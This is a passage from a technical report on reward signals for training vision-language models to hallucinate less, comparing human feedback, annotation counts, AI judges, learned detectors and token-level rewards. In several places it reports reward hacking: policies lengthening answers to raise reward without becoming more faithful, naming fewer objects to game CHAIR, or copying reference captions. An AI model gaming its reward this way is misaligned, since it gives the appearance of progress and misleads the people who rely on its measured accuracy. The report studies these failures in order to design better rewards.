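The calculations in the previous section assumed a reward of 1 for a faithful response and 0 for a hallucinated one. Nobody has such a reward in practice, because deciding whether a response is faithful means checking every claim in it against the image, which is the task the model fails at. Developers therefore use a substitute they can obtain for tens of thousands of responses. These substitutes differ in cost, how often they are wrong and which errors they miss.

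| Signal | Cost | Main source of noise | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | About $0.30 each in 2023, plus a reward model | Careless annotators, and a reward model that learns the wrong lesson | Anything the reward model cannot detect in the image |
| Object annotations | Very little on annotated images, but few images have them | Missing labels and mismatched words | Wrong attributes and relations, and objects outside the list |
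| AI judges | Several model calls per response | The judge's own hallucinations | Mistakes that the judge and the policy share |
| Learned detectors | One training run, then very little | Errors in the labels used to train the detector | Kinds of error that those labels leave out |

### Human comparisons

Sun and colleagues released LLaVA-RLHF in 2023 and described it as the first vision-language model trained successfully on human feedback. They told crowdworkers comparing pairs of responses to consider helpfulness only when both were equally faithful, so a useful, detailed answer lost to a plainer one if any of its detail was invented.

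The comparisons cover only 10,000 pairs, but PPO needs a score for every new response the policy writes. A reward model fills this gap. It is a copy of the vision-language model that outputs a single number *r* instead of the next word, and its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the crowdworker preferred. This is the same Bradley–Terry assumption that DPO makes, applied here to a separate network.

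In this design, the reward model can be as poor at recognising hallucinations as the policy. Sun and colleagues built theirs from a version of LLaVA that had already learned from the flawed synthetic dialogues, and it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's responses. As a result, PPO made responses longer, which raised the reward without making them more faithful. This affected the scores of the 7-billion-parameter policy.

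| Training | LLaVA-Bench (general helpfulness) | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| 13B reward model with factual text | 94.1 | 2.1 |

A larger reward model made the policy considerably more helpful, as judged by GPT-4, but did not improve its hallucination score. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model text about the image. For COCO photographs, this was the five human-written captions, and for some question-answering data it was human explanations of the correct answer. The reward model had this text both when it learned from the comparisons and when it scored the policy. If the policy invented a rider, the reward model could compare the response with five captions that mention no rider, so it did not have to detect from the image that the motorcycle was empty.

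The improvement from 1.8 to 2.1 is modest for a test with 96 questions. The method also penalised wrong answers to multiple-choice and yes/no questions, so the captions may not account for all of the improvement. Because captions are incomplete, a reward model that relies on them may treat a real object as invented when none of the five writers mentioned it.

Even the examples that Sun and colleagues chose to illustrate their model are mixed. LLaVA-RLHF declined to guess the gender of the parked motorcycle's rider, but went on to discuss whether "the rider" was a man or a woman. It named a particular Houston airport when asked where a photograph with a "Welcome to Houston, Texas" sign was taken. The reference answer includes only the inference that the place is an airport in Houston.

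Later tests of LLaVA-RLHF gave conflicting results. A 2025 retest found that the 7-billion-parameter model hallucinated in 46.6% of its AMBER responses, against 34.7% for its base model. On Object HalBench, which applies CHAIR to image descriptions, LLaVA-RLHF had a lower CHAIRs score than LLaVA-1.5-7B, at 38.1% against 46.3%. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected these two scores from earlier publications. Longer responses may explain part of the AMBER result, but human feedback in this form did not reliably reduce hallucination.

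Human judgement is noisy. *ALOHa* (2024) introduces a measure of hallucination in captions, along with a reference set in which annotators were asked to mark every hallucinated word. It reports that the first labels, from crowdworkers, were not good enough, so trained experts labelled the final test set of only 400 captions. Choosing the better of two responses is easier than marking words, but crowdworkers who miss an invented object when marking will presumably also miss it when comparing.

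Sun and colleagues also tried a less compute-intensive use of their reward model, filtering LLaVA's original training data and then fine-tuning on what remained. Removing between 30% and 70% of the data left MMHal-Bench scores almost unchanged. They suggest that the reward model may have been too weak, and that a model that sees only good examples never learns which of its own responses are wrong.

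### Counting against object annotations

When people have already listed the objects in an image, a program can score a response without further human work. Captioning systems before 2018 used a similar method when they trained on CIDEr, a metric that measures similarity to human captions. As the first section described, hallucination often rose. Rohrbach and colleagues suggested that CIDEr penalises invented objects too little. A caption that matches the human ones except for an invented "fork" still scores well.

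CHAIR-DPO, the method Compagnoni and colleagues used in the experiments on β, penalises invented objects directly by preferring the response with the lower CHAIRi in each pair, without anyone having to look at either response. For the frisbee photograph in the first section, caption A has a CHAIRi of 25% because of the invented car and caption B has 0%, so the pair teaches the model to prefer B.

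The label records which response is better but not by how much. A pair with CHAIRi of 0% and 50% has the same label as one with 20% and 25%. From the second pair, the model learns to imitate a response in which a fifth of the object mentions are invented. Because B is labelled better than A, the model also learns to leave out the frisbee.

Online reinforcement learning can use the same count as a numerical reward. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy can exploit CHAIR by naming fewer objects, so their reward combines precision and object recall in an F1 score. They trained InstructBLIP using PPO with a KL penalty, adjusting a number of parameters equal to less than 0.01% of the model's total. They report that hallucination fell by up to 41% on COCO and 29% on Visual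 Genome, which has more complex scenes.

In one example published by Nguyen and colleagues, the original model described a skier in a red jacket and black pants passing a series of orange flags, but added a snowboarder, a group of spectators and a chairlift that were not there. The trained model's caption omits these inventions. It also omits the flags, which the researchers do not mark as an invention. COCO has no category for flags, so if the reward counts only objects on COCO's list, as CHAIR does, omitting them does not lower the reward.

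A program that only looks for the word "dog" also counts a hallucination when a response correctly states that there is no dog in the picture. A model trained on such a count would learn to avoid denying that something is present, even when a question wrongly assumes that it is.

The annotations also limit the method to certain kinds of images. COCO's 80 categories suit photographs of streets and kitchens, but not charts or medical scans. When the reward and the test both use these categories, part of any improvement may come from the model learning COCO's labelling conventions, such as what counts as a dining table. AMBER's longer list of objects makes it a better check on such training, though neither list would reveal an increase in wrong colours.

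### AI judges that check one claim at a time

A second vision-language model can judge responses about any image and look for any kind of error. But a general question such as "Which description is more accurate?" requires the judge to check dozens of details at once, which is hard for a model that also hallucinates.

*RLAIF-V* uses a language model to split each response into separate factual claims and rewrite each claim as a yes/no question. An open vision-language model then answers each question from the image. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as rejected. Each response's score is minus its number of rejected claims, and the higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair.

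For caption A, the questions in this procedure might be whether a person is throwing a frisbee, whether the throw is towards a dog and whether a car is nearby. A competent judge rejects only the car, so A scores −1. Unlike CHAIR, the procedure would also detect the error in a caption in which the dog throws the frisbee.

The results are among the strongest for any source of feedback. Zhang and colleagues list a CHAIRs score of 10.5% on Object HalBench for a model trained with *RLAIF-V*, compared with 38.1% for LLaVA-RLHF. The two methods also differ in training algorithm and data, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to better feedback. The section on testing covers how much of the gain remains when models name the same number of objects.

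In one experiment, the model being trained also judged the claims. *RLAIF-V* (2024) reports that OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, reduced its rate of object hallucination by 76.8% by learning from its own verdicts. Human raters still found hallucinations in 35.6% of its responses on MHumanEval, a test that covers more than objects.

According to Zhang and colleagues, a model can correct itself because recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. While writing a description, the model has to continue its own text, and having mentioned a plate of food makes it more likely to mention a fork. A separate question about the fork removes most of that text, so the text has less influence on the answer.

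This works only for errors that the model makes when describing an image but not when answering questions about it. In the POPE experiments described earlier, InstructBLIP's captions never included an object that it had marked absent in its answers, so using those answers as a check would have corrected very little. Zhang and colleagues independently found that InstructBLIP was poor at detecting its own hallucinations. If the image encoder cannot distinguish a scooter from a motorcycle, the model will write "motorcycle" and then confirm it when asked.

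Counting rejected claims also penalises thorough responses. Suppose the judge is wrong about one claim in ten, whether the claim is true or false. A response with ten true claims then has one rejected claim on average. So does a response with one true claim and one false claim, because the judge rejects the false claim 90% of the time and the true one 10% of the time. Dividing by the number of claims would remove this bias, but a model could then reduce the penalty for a false claim by adding obviously true ones.

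*ClaimDiff-RL* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also compares captions claim by claim, because a single verdict on a long caption does not identify which part is wrong. The comparison is meant to register omitted details as well as invented ones.

### A detector trained on the model's own verdicts

Asking a large model about every claim is slow. Phase-wise Self-reward collects the large model's answers once, on a large training set, and then trains a small detector to reproduce them. Zhang and colleagues use the detector to steer a frozen model as it generates text, but the detector could also supply a reward for training.

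The data come from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which described COCO images under four conditions. It received either the clean image or one with added noise, and either an ordinary prompt or one that encouraged it to add plausible objects. These conditions produced many more hallucinations than normal use would. A program cut the descriptions into short phrases, and LLaVA judged each phrase against the clean image, checking objects, quantities, positions and attributes. The probabilities it gave to its two verdicts served as a measure of confidence.

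The detector itself is a version of CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn an image and a piece of text into vectors. Its score for a phrase *s* and an image *I* is the cosine similarity

$$R(I,s)=\cos\big(\mathbf{v}_I,\mathbf{t}_s\big),$$

which is high when the two vectors point in the same direction. Training raises the score of grounded phrases and requires hallucinated phrases for the same image to score lower by a margin. It also pulls the hallucinated phrases for an image closer together, and gives less weight to examples on which LLaVA was unsure. The training set had about 400,000 grounded phrases and 40,000 hallucinated ones. The run took 7.5 hours on eight consumer graphics cards, which makes this a cheap source of feedback.

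LLaVA's verdicts were fairly accurate, agreeing with AMBER's evaluation program on 87% of 3,407 samples. The detector trained on them did less well, classifying 80.5% of sentences correctly on a test built from AMBER, compared with 75.0% for the version of CLIP it started from. On MHal-Detect, a set of detailed human annotations, the detector's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 68.9% for CLIP.

The published figures do not show how good the detector is, because they contradict each other about the makeup of the test set. On the AMBER test, the detector's precision and recall were both about 89% and its accuracy was 80.5%, which implies that about 87% of the sentences belong to the class counted as positive. A program that gave every sentence that label would then be right 87% of the time and beat the detector. But the figures for another model, FG-CLIP, on the same test imply that the positive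 class is only 45% of the sentences.

The detector's effect during generation is better evidence that the additional training helped. When ordinary CLIP similarity guided generation, LLaVA-1.5-7B's object recall on AMBER fell from 51.0% to 41.7%. With the trained detector, recall fell only to 48.2%, and hallucination was reduced further. But the approach depends heavily on which model supplies the verdicts. A detector trained on the verdicts of the newer LLaVA-NeXT-7B did not substantially improve that model, so Zhang and colleagues guided it with the detector trained on LLaVA-1.5's verdicts. This report later covers CSR, another method in which a model helps to reward itself, and the theoretical guarantees claimed for it.

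### Mixing signals

Each signal misses different errors, so combining several might catch more of them. HAIT does this for captioning with Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model. It first fine-tunes the model on human captions, then uses reinforcement learning with three main rewards.

The first reward scores the caption for invented objects. The second compares the model's caption with a human one after deleting the words they share. If the human caption is "a dog on a bench" and the model writes "a dog on a skateboard", only "bench" and "skateboard" remain, and the reward favours making "bench" more likely than it was under an earlier version of the policy. For the third, a text-only language model compares the caption with several human captions and rates it from 1 to 5.

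| Reward | Weight in first epoch | Weight in second epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Invented objects | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Difference from the human caption | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Language model's rating | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Base reward | 0.05 | 0 |

Each epoch, or pass through the 118,000 training examples, takes 30 hours on eight data-centre processors. The weights change because HAIT's developers want the model to learn first which objects are present and then to correct finer errors. CHAIR fell fastest when training used only the object reward, which is unsurprising because that reward and CHAIR both count invented objects.

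In the hardest setting of POPE, HAIT raised the model's accuracy from 82.3% to 86.7%. Precision rose from 79.8% to 86.5% while recall stayed at about 87%, so the model marked fewer absent objects as present without missing more real ones. The developers also report that long descriptions still reached the maximum length, so shorter output does not explain the improvement, although a description of the same length can name fewer objects.

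Two of the mixture's three signals compare text with text, so they cannot confirm a correct detail that no human caption mentions, and they reward imitation of human captions. One of HAIT's published examples appears to show such imitation. The trained model's description of a restaurant table repeats whole sentences from the reference description, including a remark that no bottles are present. It has "precisely several ripe bananas" where the reference has "precisely five ripe bananas". The photograph alone could hardly produce such an overlap, so the model had probably learned the wording during training. A reward based on similarity to the reference would score this text highly whether or not the model had used the photograph.

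HAIT compared the language model's ratings with human ratings on 250 captions written by people. Captions that people rated 2 received an average of 1.96 from the model, and those they rated 4 received 3.92. Individual ratings can still be far off when the averages are this close, and training uses the individual ratings. The comparison also provides little evidence of how well the model rates fluent machine-written captions with a single invented object, which are the ones that matter here.

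### What a judge's errors do to training

Every signal above is sometimes wrong, and a judge's accuracy can be misleading about how much damage its errors do. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 captions contain a hallucination and that a judge is right 90% of the time on both faithful and hallucinated captions. It flags 90 of the hallucinated captions and 90 of the 900 faithful ones, so half of the captions it flags are faithful.

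The proportion depends on how common hallucination is, so it changes as training succeeds.

| Captions that hallucinate | Flagged captions that are faithful | Unflagged captions that hallucinate |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 17% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 92% | 0.1% |

When 35% of captions contain hallucinations, roughly where LLaVA-1.5-7B starts on AMBER, most of the judge's flags are correct. Once training has reduced the rate to 1%, more than nine in ten flags fall on faithful captions, even though the judge is as accurate as before.

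The effect of the judge's mistakes depends on whether they are random, meaning that the judge might give a different verdict on a second look at the same caption. If they are, a faithful caption receives an average reward of 0.9 and a hallucinated one 0.1, so the difference is 0.8 instead of 1. Only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimum, so the best policy is the one that a perfect judge would produce with β 25% larger. Random errors weaken the signal and slow training, but training still favours faithful captions.

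Real judges tend to make the same mistake every time, and this changes the optimum itself. With a very small β, the policy keeps only captions that the judge does not flag, which in the example are 810 faithful captions and 10 hallucinated ones. The hallucination rate falls from 10% to 1.2% and can go no lower, but the policy also loses 90 faithful captions. If the lost captions share a feature, training removes it from the model's writing. For instance, if a judge overlooks small objects, it would reject every caption that mentions a distant bird or a wristwatch, and the policy would learn not to mention them, even though its measured hallucination rate would look excellent.

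GRPO can amplify such mistakes. If one caption in ten contains a hallucination and errors occur independently, 43% of groups of eight contain only faithful captions. A perfect judge would give all eight the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing from them. The judge with 90% accuracy wrongly flags at least one of the eight 57% of the time. If it flags exactly one, dividing by the small standard deviation gives that faithful caption an advantage of −2.65, twice the penalty for a hallucinated caption in the earlier example, where three of the eight contained hallucinations.

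With DPO, the judge's errors affect what the model learns from the preference pairs. Suppose each pair prefers an unflagged caption to a flagged one. In the example, about 49% of pairs correctly prefer a faithful caption to a hallucinated one, and fewer than 1% have the order reversed. But another 49% consist of two faithful captions, one of which the judge wrongly flagged. From these pairs the model learns whatever distinguishes the captions the judge flags from those it doesn't, which may have nothing to do with faithfulness.

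Hallucinations in the preferred responses do a different kind of harm, because training then makes them more likely. They are rare in the example, at 1.2%, but the rate would be 5.6% for a model that hallucinates 35% of the time. Methods that only rank responses let in more, because when two descriptions both contain an invented object, one of them still becomes the preferred response. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, argue that existing ways of labelling pairs add hallucinations to the training samples in this way and may strengthen the model's tendency to hallucinate. They train a classifier to label each response as clean or hallucinated, and only responses labelled clean can be preferred.

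The most effective way to reduce the share of false flags is to make the judge more reliable on faithful captions. If the judge in the example wrongly flagged 1% of them instead of 10%, and still missed a tenth of the hallucinations, the faithful share of its flags would fall from 50% to 9%. If it instead caught every hallucination but raised just as many false alarms, the share would fall only to 47%. A single accuracy figure does not separate the two kinds of error. For example, GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts on MMHal-Bench 94% of the time when Sun and colleagues gave it the image's object categories and a human-written answer. But they had chosen the questions because LLaVA hallucinated on them, so the figure is weak evidence of how often GPT-4 would wrongly flag the responses of a model that seldom hallucinates.

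## Rewarding parts of a response instead of the whole

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, a single reward for a whole caption shows only that something in it is wrong, not which words are wrong. Researchers call the problem of identifying those words credit assignment.

Suppose a caption of 100 tokens is accurate except for an eight-token clause about a car that is not there. If it is one of three hallucinated captions in a group of eight, GRPO gives all 100 tokens an advantage of −1.29, as in the earlier example. Training therefore lowers the probability of the 92 tokens that describe the image correctly as well as the eight that do not.

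Some of this damage cancels out across the group. A true detail that appears in all eight captions gets 5 × 0.77 from the faithful ones and 3 × −1.29 from the others, which adds up to zero. But suppose a distant bench appears in all three hallucinated captions and only two of the faithful ones, because captions that mention small things are also more likely to contain errors. Its total is 2 × 0.77 − 3 × 1.29, or −2.3, so the model learns not to mention a bench that is in the image.

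Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in practice in *Beyond Saying Less*. Descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 6.4 clauses, of which only 0.8 named an invented object. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, which all give every token in a response the same advantage. The F1 score of its AMBER descriptions fell from 76.5 to 69.9 with GRPO, 61.1 with DAPO and 68.3 with Dr. GRPO. In a separate test of detailed descriptions, the average number of individual facts fell from 41.6 to 31.7 with GRPO and 24.3 with DAPO.

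The four methods below try to direct the reward at the words responsible. (SARGO, a reward design in the next section, also weights tokens.)

### Human corrections: RLHF-V

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to rewrite the false parts of a response and leave the rest unchanged. The original and corrected versions form a preference pair. The 1,400 annotated responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%, so the labels include errors that a list of objects would miss.

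Two independently written responses also differ in length, style and choice of words, and DPO may learn any of these differences. Pairing a response with its corrected version removes most of them. Before the first correction, the two responses contain the same tokens in the same context, so their terms in the DPO loss cancel exactly. The terms for unchanged tokens after a correction nearly cancel, since only the earlier text differs. Ordinary DPO on such pairs therefore already concentrates on the corrected words.

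Dense DPO, the training method in RLHF-V, increases this concentration. It replaces the log-probability of a response with a weighted average,

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\in\text{unchanged}}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\gamma\sum_{t\in\text{corrected}}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],$$

where γ is greater than 1 and *N* is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. If 10 of 100 tokens are corrections and γ is 5, their share of the weight rises from 10% to 36%. Dividing by *N*, here 140, also shrinks the difference between the two responses. The policy must therefore move further to fit the same preference, and a β chosen for ordinary DPO would be a much weaker penalty.

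The method requires extra time from annotators but no additional model for training. On Object HalBench, the full method lowered CHAIRs from 50.5% for its base model, Muffin, to 12.2%. LLaVA-RLHF, which learned from whole-response comparisons, scored 38.1%. On MHumanEval, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, compared with 72.6% for LLaVA-RLHF.

These gaps overstate the value of finer credit. The two methods use different base models, and RLHF-V also stopped cropping training images and fine-tuned on human-labelled questions and answers, a step that Yu and colleagues found reduced hallucination considerably by itself. The relevant comparison is between dense and ordinary DPO, and they report that dense DPO made better use of the corrections. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs already focuses on the corrected words, so most of the benefit probably comes from the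 corrections and less from γ. Later work has tried to replace the annotators. For example, *Cat-PO* (Zheng et al., 2026) calculates each token's reward from its relevance to the image.

### Redrawing the image: ESREAL

*Exploiting Semantic Reconstruction to Mitigate Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents ESREAL, a method that needs no human labels. An image generator draws a picture from the caption, and an object detector matches the caption's phrases to regions in both the drawing and the original photograph. If the caption mentions a car, the drawing will probably contain one. If the detector finds the car in the drawing but not in the photograph, the word "car" receives a penalty of −1.

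Two other penalties cover attributes and positions. For an object found in both pictures, CLIP compares the two regions, and the penalty is (similarity − 1)/2. For a word such as "left", the method draws an arrow between the two objects in each picture and penalises a difference in direction. PPO then uses the per-token reward

$$r_t=\alpha\,(p_{\text{obj}}+p_{\text{att}}+p_{\text{rel}})_t+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{rec}}\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

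where $r_{\text{rec}}$ measures how similar the two whole pictures are and arrives with the last token. Because drawings vary, ESREAL makes four for every caption, so each training sample requires four runs of an image generator plus the detector and CLIP.

| Model | CHAIRs before | CHAIRs after | Object recall before | Object recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64% | 43% | 45% | 42% |
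| InstructBLIP (3B) | 48% | 35% | 36% | 34% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 (7B) | 67% | 62% | 44% | 44% |

Kim and colleagues write that object recall improved, but in their results it fell for two models and stayed the same for the third. The attribute penalty may be part of the reason. A drawing of "a brown dog" will never match the real dog exactly, so even an accurate mention is penalised. At a similarity of 0.7 the penalty is −0.15, which the model can avoid by not mentioning the dog. The researchers included $r_{\text{rec}}$ partly to stop the model from avoiding penalties by omitting objects, but it seems to have succeeded only in part.

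They also report that penalising individual tokens worked better than giving the whole caption a single reward. But PPO scores each token using the rewards that follow it as well as its own, so the penalty for "car" also counts against the words before it, except where the critic had already predicted the penalty.

### Scoring each clause: SCAPO

Long and colleagues call their own method SCAPO. It splits a response into clauses and looks up the objects named in each one. With the settings they used, clause *j* receives

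$$r_j=\begin{cases}-1&\text{if it names any absent object}\\+1&\text{if it names a new object that is present, and no absent one}\\0&\text{if it only repeats objects already named}\\-0.1&\text{if it names no listed object.}\end{cases}$$

Every token in the clause gets this number as its advantage. SCAPO has no critic, does not compare responses within a group and does not carry rewards from one clause to another. It keeps PPO's clipped loss and a KL penalty with β = 0.01.

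A model might caption a photograph without a car "A person throws a frisbee, a dog jumps for it, and a car stands behind them". If the commas separate the clauses, the three clauses score +1, +1 and −1, so training reinforces the clauses about the frisbee and the dog and suppresses only the one about the car. The result depends on sentence structure, though. Caption A from the first section, "A person throws a frisbee to a dog beside a car", might count as a single clause, and every word would then receive −1, as in GRPO.

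The labels come from a new dataset, DOPA, which records whether each of 160 kinds of object is present in each of 5,000 COCO images. A 27-billion-parameter model made these 800,000 judgements, and the researchers refined its instructions until a random sample of 30 images per object contained no errors. Training can then look up each label in a table. The check is limited, because 30 correct answers in a row are still plausible with an error rate of nearly 10%. Almost half of the objects appear in fewer than 100 images, so a random sample of 30 would usually include at most one image containing the object, which is too few to show how often the model overlooks it.

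To test the labels separately from the method, Long and colleagues also trained SCAPO with COCO's sparser annotations.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CHAIRi on AMBER | Recall on AMBER | Recall of COCO objects | Recall of DOPA objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.9% | 64.0% | 64.3% | 50.5% |
| SCAPO with COCO labels | 4.6% | 66.1% | 78.8% | 52.0% |
| SCAPO with DOPA labels | 4.8% | 73.2% | 73.7% | 69.6% |

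With the DOPA labels, F1 on AMBER reached 82.8, nearly 13 points above GRPO on the same data. Almost all of the improvement over the untrained model came from object recall. The share of named objects that were invented barely changed, so the trained model, which names more objects, also invents about a tenth more per description on average. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 39.6% to 33.3%, a difference of six questions out of 96. SCAPO therefore makes descriptions more complete, which is valuable, but leaves their accuracy about the same.

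The comparison with GRPO also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from finer credit, because SCAPO rewards different behaviour. Long and colleagues tried two rewards for the whole response. One that counted only hallucination brought CHAIRi down to 4%, but object recall collapsed. One based on F1 raised recall, but CHAIRi climbed to 17%. They attribute both failures to response-level credit, but the second may come from F1 itself. Naming one more object raises F1 on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F1. The untrained model's F1 on the DOPA labels is 64%, so a guess needs only a little more than a 32% chance of being right to raise it on average. With SCAPO, a guess in its own clause must be right at least 45% of the time to earn more than a clause that names no object, and adding a guess to a clause that already scores +1 can only lower the reward.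 SCAPO would therefore discourage wild guesses even if it gave each response a single total.

Giving credit to individual objects instead of whole clauses did not help, because training became unstable and both recall and hallucination rose. The researchers think that crediting objects separately breaks up units of meaning. Rewarding clauses also has a drawback. If the car is red, "a blue car stands behind them" still scores +1, so training reinforces "blue" as well as "car".

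### Rewarding tokens that lead to the right answer: COPO

COPO applies to models that reason before answering. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *COPO* that rewarding only the final answer can make that answer depend on irrelevant parts of the image. In their test on 500 COCO images, background regions accounted for 32% of the image's measured influence on LLaVA before training, 42% after GRPO and 21% after COPO.

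The method estimates how much each reasoning token contributes to a correct answer. Let $v(y_{\le t})$ be the average reward of eight answers sampled after the model has written the first *t* tokens. The token's sufficiency is the improvement it brings, and its necessity is the reward lost when the method masks it:

$$S_{\text{suff}}(t)=\max\big(0,\;v(y_{\le t})-v(y_{<t})\big),\qquad S_{\text{nec}}(t)=r(a)-r(a_{\text{mask }t}),$$

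where *a* is the original answer and $a_{\text{mask }t}$ is the answer without token *t*. Each token's reward is 0.35 times the sum of the two. An earlier version of the work, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hacking Hallucinations of MLLMs with Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, gives the way this enters GRPO:

$$\hat A_{i,t}=A_{i,t}+\eta\sum_{j\ge t}\tilde r_{i,j},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the token reward after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation over all tokens in the group.

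Labelling takes little compute. For questions, a program checks whether the answer matches the recorded one, and for captions it matches words to COCO's 80 categories. Sampling takes more, because 100 reasoning tokens require about 900 extra answers. *COPO* reports 73.6 GPU-hours against 62.0 for GRPO, an increase of 19%. But the method calculates the token rewards once, before training, and the published comparison doesn't make clear whether the 73.6 hours include that step.

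The best evidence that COPO improves on a whole-response reward comes from adding it to three existing methods on LLaVA-1.5. CHAIRs fell from 21.3% to 19.3% with DAPO, from 22.1% to 19.6% with Dr. GRPO and from 21.5% to 19.2% with GCPO. On 500 images, each drop amounts to 10 to 13 captions. The drops are consistent but small compared with the improvement from whole-response training alone, as the 2025 version lists 45.0% for untrained LLaVA-1.5. These results do not include object recall, so any of the drops could partly reflect captions that mention fewer objects.

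The 2025 version has a weaker comparison. It describes one row of Qwen-VL results as standard GRPO, but that row's CHAIR and POPE scores are identical to the untrained model's. The reported fall in CHAIRs from 46.0% to 40.0% is therefore probably due to all the training, not the token rewards alone.

COPO also rewards usefulness, which differs from faithfulness. In the geometry experiments in the first section, models could reach correct answers without seeing the diagram. An invented step would score well on sufficiency if it helped the model guess correctly, while an accurate remark irrelevant to the question would score nothing.

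### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards inside a response can speed up learning, but they can also change what the model learns to do. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell identified a form of extra reward that never changes the best policy. One assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every situation and rewards each step by the change in it. For text, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, so the added reward is

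$$F_t=\Phi(x,y_{\le t})-\Phi(x,y_{<t}),$$

with the potential of a finished response set to zero. (The general formula includes a discount for later rewards, which training on text usually omits.)

Suppose Φ, the chance that a caption will turn out faithful, starts at 65%. It rises a little with each safe phrase and drops to zero once the caption mentions the car.

| Text written | Added reward, caption with the car | Added reward, caption without it |
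|---|---|---|
| "A person throws a frisbee" | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| "to a dog" | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| "beside a car" | −0.75 | (not written) |
| End of caption | 0 | −0.75 |
| Total | −0.65 | −0.65 |

The penalty falls on the mention of the car, but both captions receive the same total shaping reward. The totals always match because every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −Φ(*x*). The faithful caption still earns its ordinary reward of 1 at the end, so it remains better by exactly 1.

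The result also holds with a KL penalty. In the formula for the optimal policy, adding the same constant to every response's reward multiplies the numerator and the normaliser *Z* by the same factor, which cancels. But if the added total differs between two responses that the reference policy can produce, their relative probability at the optimum changes. Token rewards therefore preserve the goal only if they add up to the same total for every response to a given prompt.

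### Do the token rewards change the goal?

COPO comes closest to passing. Its sufficiency score is the change in a potential (the answer's expected reward), but with negative changes replaced by zero. If the expected reward rises directly from 0.5 to 0.9, the scores add up to 0.4. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.8, drops to 0.4 after a misleading remark and then recovers to 0.9, they add up to 0.8, twice as much. Ng and colleagues discuss a case of the same mistake, in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, and learned to ride in circles.

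Sampling noise adds to the problem, because two averages of eight answers often differ by chance when the model is equally likely to be right or wrong. Since COPO keeps only the positive differences, a token with no effect receives about 0.10 on average before weighting. Once the answer is settled, such a token receives nothing. Normalising the rewards removes their overall average but still favours tokens written while the answer is uncertain. Keeping the negative differences would fix both faults in the sufficiency score. The necessity score would still fail the test, since its total varies from response to response.

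ESREAL and SCAPO fail because of their design. Token rewards make up most of their training objective, so a caption with an invented car must receive a lower total reward than one without it. The side effects of these rewards also become part of the objective. In ESREAL with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for instance, the −0.15 reward for accurately mentioning the dog would roughly halve the probability of that caption relative to one that omits the dog, before counting the reward for the overall picture. SCAPO rewards naming listed objects in separate clauses, and the model learned to name those objects. Training with COCO labels raised recall of COCO objects by 14.5 points but recall of the longer DOPA list by only 1.5.

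SCAPO also departs from the usual setting by ignoring how a clause affects later ones. If "the table is laid for dinner" leads the model to mention a fork that isn't in the image, the earlier clause is not penalised. Training therefore optimises each clause separately rather than the total reward for the response.

Dense DPO adds no reward, but its token weights change the training objective. DPO matches the KL-regularised objective because its loss contains the log-probability of each response. Dense DPO replaces this with a weighted average of token log-probabilities, so the derivation and the formula for the optimal policy no longer apply.

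Changing the goal may be the right choice, but the new rewards need as much scrutiny as any others. If an experiment compares token rewards with an unrelated whole-response reward, any gain could come from finer credit assignment or from the new goal. A better control would sum the token rewards and use the total as a single reward for the whole response, with the same data, β and number of samples.

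Developers who want to assign credit more finely without changing the training objective could estimate Φ at the end of each clause by sampling several continuations and judging them. Six clauses with eight continuations each would require 48 continuations for every caption in training, and the judge's mistakes would carry over into the estimates. Potential-based shaping would also preserve any fault in the original reward. If that reward counts only invented objects, the best policy still produces captions that mention as little as the KL penalty allows, however precisely training assigns credit. SCAPO's higher recall came from rewarding the model for mentioning things, an incentive that potential-based shaping of a hallucination penalty could not have added.

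## Rewards that penalise omission and allow abstention

A model can satisfy a reward that counts only errors by writing less. Nguyen and colleagues tested the extent of this effect by training InstructBLIP on COCO images with two rewards. One was 1 − CHAIRi, which counts only errors, and the other was the F1 score described earlier.

| Reward | Precision | Object recall | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|
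| Before training | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| 1 − CHAIRi | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| F1 | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

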